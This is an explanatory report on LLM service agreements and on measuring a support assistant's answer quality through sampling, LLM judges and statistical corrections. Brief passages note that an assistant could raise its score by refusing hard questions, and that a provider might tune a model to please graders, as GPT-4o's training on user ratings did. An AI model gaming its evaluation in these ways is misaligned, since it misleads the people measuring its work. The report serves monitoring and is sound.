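Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, publishes speed targets for a service called priority processing. Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on software contracts, reports that Microsoft also credits 10% of the month's Azure OpenAI charge when availability falls below 99.9%.

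In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six chat services, including Google's Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. They excluded enterprise accounts, so their findings do not cover what Google promises its business customers.

| Service | Uptime | Speed | Credits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast mode | 99.9% for Enterprise customers | 50 to 100 tokens per second, depending on the model, up to GPT-5.6; no promise for GPT-6 models | Possible under eligible Enterprise agreements if speed targets are missed | Long inputs excluded for some models; traffic that grows too fast may drop to standard service |
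| OpenAI Scale Tier | 99.9% for Enterprise customers | 50 to 100 tokens per second, depending on the model | Same treatment as Fast mode | Long inputs excluded for some models |
| Anthropic standard tier | Best effort | No figure | None mentioned | Default for all requests |
| Anthropic Priority Tier | Target of 99.5% | No figure | None mentioned | No longer on sale; requests above the customer's capacity drop to standard |
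| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | 99.9%, according to Redress Compliance | Targets of 50 to 100 tokens per second with priority processing | 10% of the month's charge below 99.9% uptime, according to Redress Compliance | Some long inputs drop to standard service |
| Google Gemini for consumers | No assurance | No assurance | No performance promise to trigger one | Google may change the service without notice |

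Providers make fewer of these promises for their newest models. OpenAI's speed agreement covers models only up to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Priority Tier does not support Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. This may be because providers have less experience of how new models behave under heavy load.

The speed figures also allow more slow answers than they seem to. For most models, OpenAI's table lists a promise such as "99% > 50 tokens per second", which a footnote says applies to the median request in each five-minute period. This is most naturally read as requiring the median request to be faster than 50 tokens per second in at least 99% of those periods. Thirty days contain 8,640 five-minute periods, so the median could miss the target in 86 of them, or about seven hours in total. In the remaining periods, almost half the requests could be slow while the median still met the target. The five very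 slow requests in the earlier example would not count against a provider.

Microsoft calculates its targets in the same way, but its stated target for GPT-5.5 is above 100 tokens per second, while OpenAI's figure for the same model is 50. A buyer comparing them also needs to know which one leads to a payment if the service misses it.

Some customers may struggle to find out what their provider has promised them. OpenAI's help article *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says that the company "will be publishing SLAs", although its sales pages already list them. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked how to measure latency under Priority processing, the former name of Fast mode. An OpenAI employee replied that the latency agreement depended on the type of contract and was typically limited to larger customers. The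 company was building a dashboard for those who qualified.

Customers may also have trouble claiming credits. Redress Compliance writes that most claims fail because customers lack the telemetry to prove a breach. It also says that credits do not cover failures of the content filter or changes to the tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens). The firm sells advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in making them look difficult. Its pages also contradict each other about Azure. One describes a latency agreement for customers who reserve capacity, while the other calls the Azure agreement an uptime credit, "not a latency or quality SLA". The retailer should work from the signed contract and keep its own log of when each request started, when the first token arrived and whether the answer finished.

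### No promise about the answers

These terms contain no promise that a given share of answers will be correct, or that answers will stay as good as they were when the customer signed. OpenAI's May 2025 business contract makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suitable, and disclaims any guarantee that they will be accurate. Anthropic's January 2024 commercial terms and its terms for schools also leave the customer to judge whether outputs suit the customer's purpose and need human review.

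Consumers are in a similar position. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services' terms disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of performance, stability or accuracy. Paying customers got no more assurance than people with free accounts. All six providers could change the service without warning, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms.

OpenAI's business contract contains two promises that might help a customer if the model's answers get worse. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to their documentation "in all material respects". A fall in accuracy could break that promise only if the documentation specified how accurate the model should be. OpenAI also promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes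 to companies' terms, found this termination right in a version it captured in August 2026.

The right to leave begins when OpenAI sends a notice, so it gives little protection against a decline that nobody has recognised. Anthropic, for example, took weeks to recognise the misrouting of August 2025. A customer with a contract like OpenAI's could not have used this right during those weeks because it would have received no notice. OpenAI's contract also limits either side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

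Buying access to a fixed model version helps a little because it rules out one source of change. Scale Tier and Priority Tier commitments apply to a specific version. But the faults of August 2025 were in the routing and the serving software, so they could change the answers while the model stayed the same.

### Uptime records

Even the narrower promises about availability are hard to keep. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. An objective of 99.9% would have allowed just over two hours in the same period, and Priority Tier's 99.5% target about 11.

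The published figure covers the whole API, so it does not show that Anthropic missed the Priority Tier target. Priority customers go ahead of everyone else when the servers are overloaded, so they may have seen fewer errors. Standard-tier customers had no target percentage to compare with the published figure. If an agent's calls had failed independently at the overall rate, a task requiring 20 successful calls would have succeeded about 83% of the time.

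The same 90 days include the decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026. None of the three changes behind it took the product offline, so customers could not have detected them from the availability record.

A provider-wide availability figure can differ sharply from one customer's experience. OpenAI's figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, according to a note on its status notice *Users unable to access chat support on help center*. Suppose a model that handles 5% of a provider's requests is down for one full day in a 30-day month. Overall availability falls by only about 0.17 percentage points, but a customer who relies on that model loses access to it for 3.3% of the month.

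*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of those in language-model services. The time needed to contain incidents also differed markedly from that in other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. The people who classified the incidents agreed closely, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

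Both studies began with events already recorded as incidents. They are useful for understanding outages, but they probably undercount faults that made answers slightly worse, since many of those are never recorded as incidents.

### A quality objective for the support assistant

Since its provider promises nothing about the answers, the retailer has to write its own objective. "At least 95% of answers are acceptable over four weeks" is a start, but two managers could apply that sentence to the same conversations and get different results. The objective needs rules like these:

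| Part of the objective | The retailer's rule |
|---|---|
| Answers that count | Every answer to a real customer, including refusals and referrals to staff. Staff tests and spam do not count. Requests that get no answer belong to the availability objective. |
| Acceptable answer | It deals with the question, agrees with the order record and the policy in force that day, and follows the retailer's rules. |
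| Judges | Trained support staff who do not build the assistant. A second person independently marks one answer in ten, and a supervisor settles disagreements. |
| Sample | 500 random answers a day, with extra answers from small slices. |
| Period | Any 28 consecutive days, so that each period contains the same number of weekends. |
| Overall minimum | 95% acceptable. |
| Minimum for each slice | 90% acceptable for every language, for each topic that involves money, and for long conversations. |

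If refusals did not count, the assistant could improve its score by declining difficult questions. If staff compared answers only with the help page the assistant consulted, they would miss January's refund fault. An LLM judge could mark far more answers than staff can, but it also makes errors, so human marks would still be needed to check it.

The minimum for each slice is probably the most important rule. January's refund fault raised the overall failure rate from 4% to 4.96%, still within the 5% budget. The retailer could therefore give a false answer to every customer who asked about the refund period, 10,000 times a day, and meet its overall objective indefinitely. But the slice for those questions would score zero, well below its required minimum of 90%.

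Small slices need larger samples, however. About 2% of the assistant's customers write in Polish, so a random sample of 500 answers a day would contain about 280 Polish answers in 28 days. If 90% of Polish answers were acceptable, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Checking another 40 Polish answers a day would bring the total to about 1,400 and narrow the margin to about 1.6 points. Doing the same for ten slices of that size would take 400 extra checks a day, nearly doubling the work. The retailer would also have to weight the results so that Polish answers still made up 2% of the overall score.

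An objective of 95% still permits 1.4 million bad answers out of 28 million. The assistant usually produces 1.12 million, which leaves 280,000 before the budget runs out. The retailer chose 95% because it is slightly below the assistant's normal performance, which makes it useful for detecting a decline. Whether customers should put up with 40,000 bad answers on a normal day is a separate question, and the retailer might raise the target as the assistant improves.

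The unit of measurement also matters, because customers care whether the whole conversation solved their problem. If 96% of answers are acceptable and errors are independent, a conversation with five answers has only an 82% chance of containing no bad one. A retailer that wants to promise good conversations needs to judge whole conversations, which takes longer and yields fewer results for the same staff hours.

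Some errors are more harmful than others, but a slightly unclear delivery estimate and a false promise of a £500 refund each count as one bad answer here. The retailer could give serious errors more weight, but some events, such as revealing another customer's address, need their own measure and response, because the budget would permit a certain number of them each month.

### Agreements for agents

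Agents complicate this further because they act as well as answer, and because one company's agent may use another's services. Jouneaux and Cabot argue that existing languages for writing service-level agreements do not account for how agents' behaviour can drift as their context changes, or for the uncertainty in measurements of their quality. They propose *AgentSLA*, a language that software can read and check. It uses JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs.

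An AgentSLA agreement contains guarantee terms, each of which identifies the agent it applies to, any conditions that must hold before the promise takes effect, and one or more objectives. Each objective sets a threshold for a metric. In the published example, the average time to first token over the last ten messages must be below one second. The agreement also identifies the model behind the agent and who supplies the measurements.

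The objective in the example uses an average, so an agent can meet it despite a very slow message. If nine messages start after 0.2 seconds and one starts after eight seconds, the average is 0.98 seconds and the agent passes. Parties who cared about the slow message would need a different objective.

AgentSLA offers a drift metric that subtracts the average in one period from the average in the next. Suppose the retailer applied it to weekly quality and allowed a fall of up to one percentage point. A sudden drop from 96% to 90% would trigger the rule in the first week. If quality then stayed at 90%, the difference the following week would be zero and the agent would appear stable. A decline of half a point a week would never trigger the rule, although quality would fall by the same six points over 12 weeks. An agreement that uses this metric therefore also needs a fixed minimum for quality,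 which AgentSLA can express as a separate objective.

Jouneaux and Cabot extended ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, to choose what an agreement can measure. They added properties such as an agent's autonomy, its environmental impact, and the consistency of its outputs for the same prompt. Some of these, including creativity and diversity, have no precise metric yet. A customer could hardly measure others, such as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on its test data. The paper also defines the F1 score as a combination of accuracy and recall, whereas the standard definition combines precision and recall. In a contract, this error could lead the two sides to calculate different scores and disagree about whether the agent had passed.

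AgentSLA remains a proposal. Jouneaux and Cabot have discussed the quality model with partners in a research project but have not yet tested it formally. Their software checks whether an agreement is correctly written, but they leave monitoring agents and enforcing agreements to future work. Users cannot yet add their own metrics, so the retailer could not define "refund answers that match current policy". An agent that received such an agreement through Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for communication between agents, would ignore it because the protocol does not include service-level agreements.

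### Whether contracts should promise quality

Providers have good reasons not to guarantee that a given share of answers will be acceptable. The quality of an answer depends heavily on how the customer uses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot know the retailer's refund policy, and they don't control the help pages or the harness. A provider that guaranteed 95% acceptable answers could have to pay because the retailer failed to update a page.

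The two sides might also disagree about the score. If their reviewers differ on three answers in a hundred, they cannot settle whether the assistant reached 95% or 96%. A provider under pressure to meet a target might also tune its model to please whoever grades it, as OpenAI did unintentionally when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

Random variation is a weaker objection, because a longer measurement period mostly removes it. Suppose a contract required 95% acceptable answers every day and the assistant's true rate stayed at 96%. With 500 checks a day, the assistant would fail by chance on roughly one day in ten. If the contract instead measured the rate over 28 days, or 14,000 checks, a failure by chance would be extremely rare. The customer would have to wait longer to establish a breach, which is tolerable when claiming a refund, but an alert has to come much sooner.

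Under the present arrangement, the customer bears declines in quality that the provider is often better placed to detect and correct. Suppose the retailer pays a provider $50,000 a month under terms like those that Redress Compliance describes for Azure. A five-hour outage would leave about 208,000 questions unanswered at the assistant's average rate, and the retailer could claim a $5,000 credit. If the provider instead made a change that raised the share of bad answers from 4% to 5% for 30 days, the retailer's customers would receive 300,000 extra bad answers, and the retailer would receive no credit.

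Contract terms also affect providers' incentives. A provider that runs short of capacity may owe credits if it refuses requests, but not if it keeps answering with less computation. This matters even if providers act in good faith, because when engineers trade quality against speed or cost, the contract covers only one side of the trade.

It would be more workable for the provider to promise to keep a named model version and its default settings the same, to announce any change that might affect answers, and to keep the score on an agreed set of tasks close to its starting value. The two companies would then need to agree only on how to mark those tasks, rather than on what makes a good answer in every possible use. Small faults would still go undetected. By Miller's formula, detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,100 separate tasks in each arm, and a fault like the early misrouting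 would lower the score by even less.

Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small retailer will probably have to accept the standard contract and rely on whatever duties the law places on the provider. The retailer should then be careful about what it promises others. If it runs the same assistant for another shop and guarantees 95% acceptable answers, it takes on a risk that its supplier has declined to cover. It could charge for that risk, keep a second provider's model ready, or replace the guarantee with a right to end the contract after a bad month.

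## Scoring answers on live traffic

The retailer wants at least 95% of its support assistant's answers over 28 days to be acceptable. To measure whether it meets that objective, it has to choose which answers to check, decide who or what marks them, and allow for the marker's mistakes. A fault in any of these steps can look like a change in the assistant.

### One wrong answer

In January, after the refund period falls from 30 days to 14, a customer asks whether she can still return shoes she bought three weeks ago. The assistant reads the outdated help page and tells her she can.

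The harness logs the exchange with the usual telemetry. It should also save the order record and the policy in force at the time, since either may change before anyone checks the answer. Sampling software then determines whether the answer will be checked that day.

A redaction program can remove personal details before a reviewer, or another company's model, sees the text. But it can also remove evidence. A reviewer who can't see the purchase date can't tell that the customer missed the deadline by a week, so the program should replace the date with "21 days earlier" instead of deleting it. Discarding every conversation that contains sensitive details would be simpler, but people chasing a missing refund are probably more likely to type in their bank details, so the sample would lose some of the costliest errors.

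A rule, an LLM judge or a person then marks the answer as acceptable or bad. The mark counts towards the overall rate and towards every slice the answer belongs to, which here means refund questions, English and short conversations.

### Uniform and weighted samples

In a uniform sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in all traffic. But small categories of answers get few checks. If 5% of an assistant's answers are about money, a uniform sample of 500 contains only about 25 of them.

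The retailer could instead sample 250 of the 50,000 answers about money and 250 of the other 950,000. In January every answer about the refund period is wrong and 4% of all other answers are bad, so staff should find about 58 bad answers in the first group and ten in the second. The combined rate, 68 out of 500 or 13.6%, is far higher than the failure rate across all traffic, because money questions make up half of the sample but only 5% of the traffic.

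Weights correct this. Each sampled money answer represents 50,000 / 250 = 200 answers, and each of the others represents 950,000 / 250 = 3,800. The estimated number of bad answers is therefore 58 × 200 + 10 × 3,800 = 49,600, or 4.96% of a million, which is the true rate. In general:

estimated bad rate = (1/N) × Σ (1/πᵢ), summed over the bad answers in the sample

N is the number of answers in all traffic, and πᵢ is the chance that answer i was sampled. The formula works because a bad answer with a one-in-200 chance of selection adds 200 to the count one time in 200 and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly one.

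The table compares three ways of spending the same 500 checks in January, assuming that staff mark every answer correctly.

| Money answers among the 500 | Bad ones found in a normal month | Bad ones found in January | 95% margin for the money slice | 95% margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (uniform) | 1 | about 6 | ±16.5 points | ±1.9 points |
| 100 | 4 | about 23 | ±8.3 points | ±1.9 points |
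| 250 | 10 | about 58 | ±5.2 points | ±2.3 points |

Checking 100 answers about money barely reduces the precision of the overall estimate, but checking 250 reduces it noticeably. The retailer could also check more of the long conversations, the answers customers rate badly, or the questions unlike any it has received before.

The weights are correct only if the software records each answer's chance of selection and keeps that chance above zero. Very small chances also cause a problem, because a single bad answer that had a one-in-10,000 chance of selection adds a percentage point to that day's estimated rate.

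The chance of sampling an answer may change over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that starts each topic at a low sampling rate and raises the rate as evidence of a decline in that topic builds up. The rate depends only on earlier scores, so the chance of sampling each answer is still known.

### Rules, judges and people

The cheapest way to score an answer is with a rule. A rule can check that a link works or that a promised refund doesn't exceed the price of the order. For the shoe question, it could find the number of days in the answer and compare it with a table of current policies. But it couldn't check an answer like "yes, you still have time", which contains no number.

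An LLM judge can interpret that sentence if the retailer gives it the current policy. A trained person with the order record is the most reliable grader, though people also disagree with one another.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives approximate costs and times for these methods, drawn from earlier studies.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 answers | Time | Correlation with human marks |
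|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | $0.01 | Seconds | Not applicable |
| LLM judge | $10 to $50 | Hours | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Person | $1,000 or more | Days | 1.0, as the standard of comparison |

At these prices, judging all one million answers would cost the retailer $10,000 to $50,000 a day. Li gives much lower figures of $1.56 per 1,000 answers for a strong judge and about $0.20 for a cheap one, which come to $1,560 and $195 a day. These figures are based on roughly 600 tokens of input and 30 of output per answer. A judge that also reads an order record, a policy and a long conversation will cost more.

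The correlations are a poor guide to how many bad answers a judge catches. If 4% of answers are bad, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 96% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured the catch rate directly for an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. It compared the agent's automated quality gate with people who read the full transcripts of generated test conversations. In one batch the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another it passed all 100 conversations, although the readers had confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

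The judge detected more than those numbers suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only three things (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study is therefore better evidence of how the company connected its judge than of what language models can detect. The retailer can test for the same fault by running known bad answers through the whole pipeline and checking that they reach the dashboard.

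### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

For a judge that marks answers as good or bad, sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers it passes. Some papers treat a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two names. Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and marks all million answers on a day when 4% are bad.

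| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Good answers | 28,800 | 931,200 | 960,000 |
| All answers | 60,800 | 939,200 | 1,000,000 |

The judge reports a bad rate of 6.1%. It is wrong about only 3% of the good answers, but there are so many of them that nearly half of its flags are mistaken. The observed rate combines correct and mistaken flags:

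observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0608 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308 / 0.77 = 4.0%. The next table adds a day when the assistant gets worse and a day when only the judge does. The last column shows the corrected rate, calculated with the original sensitivity and specificity.

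| What happened | True bad rate | Judge's specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 4% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Assistant gets worse | 8% | 0.97 | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Judge gets stricter | 4% | 0.94 | 9.0% | 7.7% |

The last two days look almost the same on a dashboard. The correction doesn't help, because it uses a specificity that is no longer accurate. An engineer could spend a week looking for a fault in the assistant even though it hasn't changed.

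A weak judge makes such errors worse. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.77 here, so each point of error in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.25 points. If the divisor were 0.5, the same error would move the rate by 1.9 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of this divisor. It also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two models, because the judge may mark down one model's answers for their style, and the corrected rates would then differ even if the answers were equally good.

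The formula can also give impossible values. If the retailer's judge flagged nothing all day, the corrected bad rate would be −3.9%. Zhang, Wang and Lei ran into a version of this problem, because the correction has no failures to use when a gate never fails anything.

The retailer has to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by running the judge on answers that people have already marked, and the result is imprecise if there are too few of these answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one comparison of two test conditions in which the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

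Sensitivity is the harder of the two to estimate because only bad answers provide evidence about it. The retailer's daily random sample contains about 20 bad answers, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 18 percentage points. Netflix dealt with this shortage by deliberately building a test set with many failures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that check the short explanations of why a Netflix member might like a title. The test set held about 900 explanations that people had marked, and about 54% were failures, a far higher share than Netflix normally generates. Such a set is good for measuring the judge, but its failure rate can't be used to estimate the failure rate of the live service.

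### When the judge changes

The judge is also a model with a prompt, often running on another company's servers, so it can change for the same reasons as the assistant. Li measured how two such changes affected scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Telling the original model to mark more strictly lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.23, depending on the quality being scored and the dataset.

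A new version of a judge model can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) changed only the judge, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, in a pipeline that scores proposals. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. Adjusting for strictness could not fix this, because the scores had lost most of their information.

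The first remedy is to pin the judge, which means fixing its exact model version, prompt and settings. When the provider retires that version, the retailer should run the old and new judges on the same answers for a while and measure the new one's error rates before relying on it. As with the assistant's own model, pinning does not protect against faults in the provider's serving software.

The retailer can catch those by keeping a fixed set of old answers that people have marked and regularly having the judge score them again. The answers and the human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores must come from the judge. Li tested this with simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed partway through. With 200 fixed answers and a re-check after every fifth live answer, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50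 of 60 on the other. With 50 fixed answers and a re-check after every 20th live answer, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. At Li's prices, scoring 200 short answers again costs about 31 cents, so the retailer could afford to do it every day.

However, a fixed set of old answers cannot show how well the judge handles new questions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users start asking different things or the operator changes its policies. The retailer therefore needs to recalibrate, regularly comparing the judge with people on fresh answers. Netflix does this with about 300 newly rated texts a week while its tests are running, and retunes the judge when agreement falls too far. The retailer's staff already mark 500 random answers a day. If the judge marks them too, 28 days provide 14,000 pairs of marks,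 enough to estimate specificity to within 0.3 points and sensitivity to within about 3.3.

With both checks in place, the retailer can usually work out why the judge has started flagging more answers.

| Scores on the fixed set | Agreement with people on fresh answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Lower | The judge changed |
| Steady | Lower | The questions or policies changed, and the judge handles the new ones badly |
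| Steady | Steady | The assistant got worse, or customers are asking harder questions |

At Netflix, a text that fails the judge's check goes back to the model that wrote it for another attempt. Kong and colleagues suggest treating a sustained drop in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same drop, so this pass rate is safe to rely on only alongside a separate check on the judge.

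In January, the fixed set's old answers about the retailer's 30-day refund period become wrong under the new policy. The human marks on them remain valid if the set stores each answer with the policy that applied at the time and the judge marks the answer against that policy.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human marks

Every day the retailer has a million cheap marks from the judge and 500 better ones from its staff. Prediction-powered estimation uses both. It takes the judge's average over all the answers, then corrects it by the judge's average error on the answers that people also marked. For the bad rate, or any other mean:

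estimate = λ × (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − λ × f(xᵢ)]

The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge marked, and the second covers the n answers that both the judge and people marked. f(x) is the judge's mark for an answer and y is the human mark, with 1 for bad and 0 for acceptable. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. If λ is 0, only the human marks count. The basic version of the method sets λ to 1.

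Suppose the judge flags 6.1% of the day's traffic. Among the 500 answers that staff also checked, it flagged 31 (6.2%), but staff found 21 bad (4.2%). The judge overcounted by 2.0 percentage points in the sample, so with λ = 1 the estimated share of bad answers is 6.1 − 2.0 = 4.1%.

The answers marked by humans must be a random sample of the same traffic, or be weighted as described earlier. The estimate is then unbiased however bad the judge is, and a better judge makes it more precise. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones, and is about 0.52 for the retailer's judge. The next table compares the methods on a normal day.

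| Method | Human marks used | 95% margin for the day's bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 500 | ±1.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 500 | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 500 | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.52 | 500 | ±1.3 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction, with error rates from the past 28 days | 14,000 | ±0.4 points |

With a well-chosen λ, the judge is as useful as about 330 extra human marks a day. The older correction, using the same 500 marks, does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when that happens. The judge helps most when about half the answers are bad, because human samples are noisiest then. By their formula, if 4% of answers are bad, a judge must classify roughly 96.6% of the good answers and 96.6% of the bad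 ones correctly before the correction beats human marking alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough for that task, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The last row looks far better than the rest, but it depends on the judge's error rates being the same today as last month. A judge that caught 80% of December's mistakes could miss every wrong refund date in January if nobody has given it the new policy, and the estimate could then be off by more than ±0.4.

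The older correction does have an advantage when the human marks come from an unrepresentative set. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate even if the share of bad answers in that set differs from the share in live traffic, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. Prediction-powered estimation can be far off in this case. If the retailer took its human marks from a test set in which half the answers were bad, the method with λ = 1 would estimate a bad rate of 14.6% on a day when the true rate was 4%. Prediction-powered estimation therefore suits human marks taken from a fresh random sample of live traffic.

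The gain from adding a judge can be modest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a question-answering model with one human-marked answer and 15 others at each step, then made the questions harder. An alarm built on the combined estimate went off about 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit, compared with about 250 for human marks alone. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge cut the delay to about 170 steps.

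### Scoring an agent's whole run

An agent may take many steps before it replies, and the reply can look fine even when some of those steps were wrong. Suppose the retailer's assistant can issue refunds, and it tells a customer, "Your £40 refund is on its way." The reply is true and polite, but the assistant may have skipped the identity check, opened another customer's order first, or sent the refund twice. Naveed and colleagues add that a good final response can hide loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly completed tasks.

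Mistakes can also depend on how one message relates to another. In one of Zhang, Wang and Lei's test conversations, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer has to know what was in the cart to judge the agent's response. The judge put this kind of case in the brand voice category. Across the study, it did better with faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than with faults that involved several messages.

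A run therefore needs several scores. Rules can check many of the steps, such as whether the identity check came before the refund and whether the refund tool ran once. Software can compare the order database before and after the run, which shows whether the customer got the right result but not where a failed run went wrong. A judge or a person can read the full record to assess less clear-cut matters, such as whether the agent should have passed the case to staff. Commey also recommends measuring how often each tool succeeds and having someone review actions that the agent cannot undo.

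The retailer should sample whole runs and give each run the same chance of being picked. If it sampled individual steps, a run with 20 steps would be ten times as likely to appear as a run with two. Agents that get stuck tend to produce long runs, so the failure rate would look too high unless the retailer weighted the results.

### Monitoring by capability

Results can be grouped by the ability a task requires, as well as by topic, language or length of conversation. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for hospitals that use one language model for many tasks. Hospitals usually monitor each task separately, a habit inherited from older systems trained for a single purpose, such as predicting sepsis. The paper lists eight families of capability, including summarising, translating, classifying and extracting information, and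 suggests which of nine qualities to monitor for each, such as accuracy, tone and fairness between groups of patients.

Their example is a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, reviewers occasionally notice missing information, but too rarely to raise concern. When the hospital combines the reviewers' findings from all three tasks, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the inputs fixes the problem in all three.

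Combining the tasks' results makes a fault easier to detect. Suppose staff check 500 outputs a week from each of three tasks and normally find ten per task with missing information, but a fault raises that to 15 in each. In a single task, chance alone would produce a count that high about one week in 12, so staff would take little notice. Across all three tasks, the count rises from 30 to 45, which would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 100.

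Combining results can also hide a fault. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild version of this decline, even when the strong judge marked 30% of the answers, but a monitor that kept the topics separate did. The retailer's refund error would also barely show in a total for "answering from help pages". But a problem with reading long order histories would affect many topics slightly, so it would show up best in a combined total. The retailer can group the same marks both ways with little extra work, although each extra grouping adds another chance of a false alarm.

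Kellogg and colleagues offer a proposal and an imagined case, but no trial showing that hospitals would find more faults this way. They leave the alert thresholds to future work and expect very high-risk uses to keep their own monitoring. They recommend that LLM judges screen the outputs and people review the flagged ones. That saves staff time, but people who see only the outputs a judge flagged won't find what it missed. Kellogg and colleagues also call for periodic human checks on the judge, and those checks need to include a random sample of the outputs it passed.

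## What user complaints and usage records show

Staff and LLM judges score only the answers the retailer gives them, but customers react to all the others too, by rating them, complaining, asking again or giving up. In both of Anthropic's episodes, this kind of evidence appeared before the company found anything in its own tests. It is hard to interpret because the people who supply it are not a random sample and their expectations change.

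### Ratings, bug reports and behaviour

Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell an operator, such as a rating or a bug report. Behavioural signs are user actions the operator can count without asking anyone, such as retries, edits and abandoned sessions.

Ratings exaggerate dissatisfaction if unhappy customers are more likely to leave them. Suppose customers give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the support assistant's acceptable answers and a thumbs-down to 5% of its bad ones. On a normal day the retailer receives 4,800 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, so 29% of ratings are negative although only 4% of answers are bad. Changes in the negative share could still be informative if customers kept rating at the same rates. But if a redesigned button doubled the number of thumbs-down, the negative share would rise to 45% with no change in the assistant.

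A few people can also supply much of the feedback. On the voting site Chatbot Arena, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Experienced voters were also harsher. Among votes cast in the same month, those from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimated that if 10% of Arena votes were careless, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the rankings.

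Behavioural signs include people who never leave a rating, but most of them have an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | What else it could mean | Whose behaviour counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | The customer thought of a second question | People with complicated problems |
| Editing the output | The user's preferences changed | People who use the output in their work |
| Abandoning a session | The first answer solved the problem | People who open many short sessions |
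| An agent using different tools | The task changed | People who run many agents at once |

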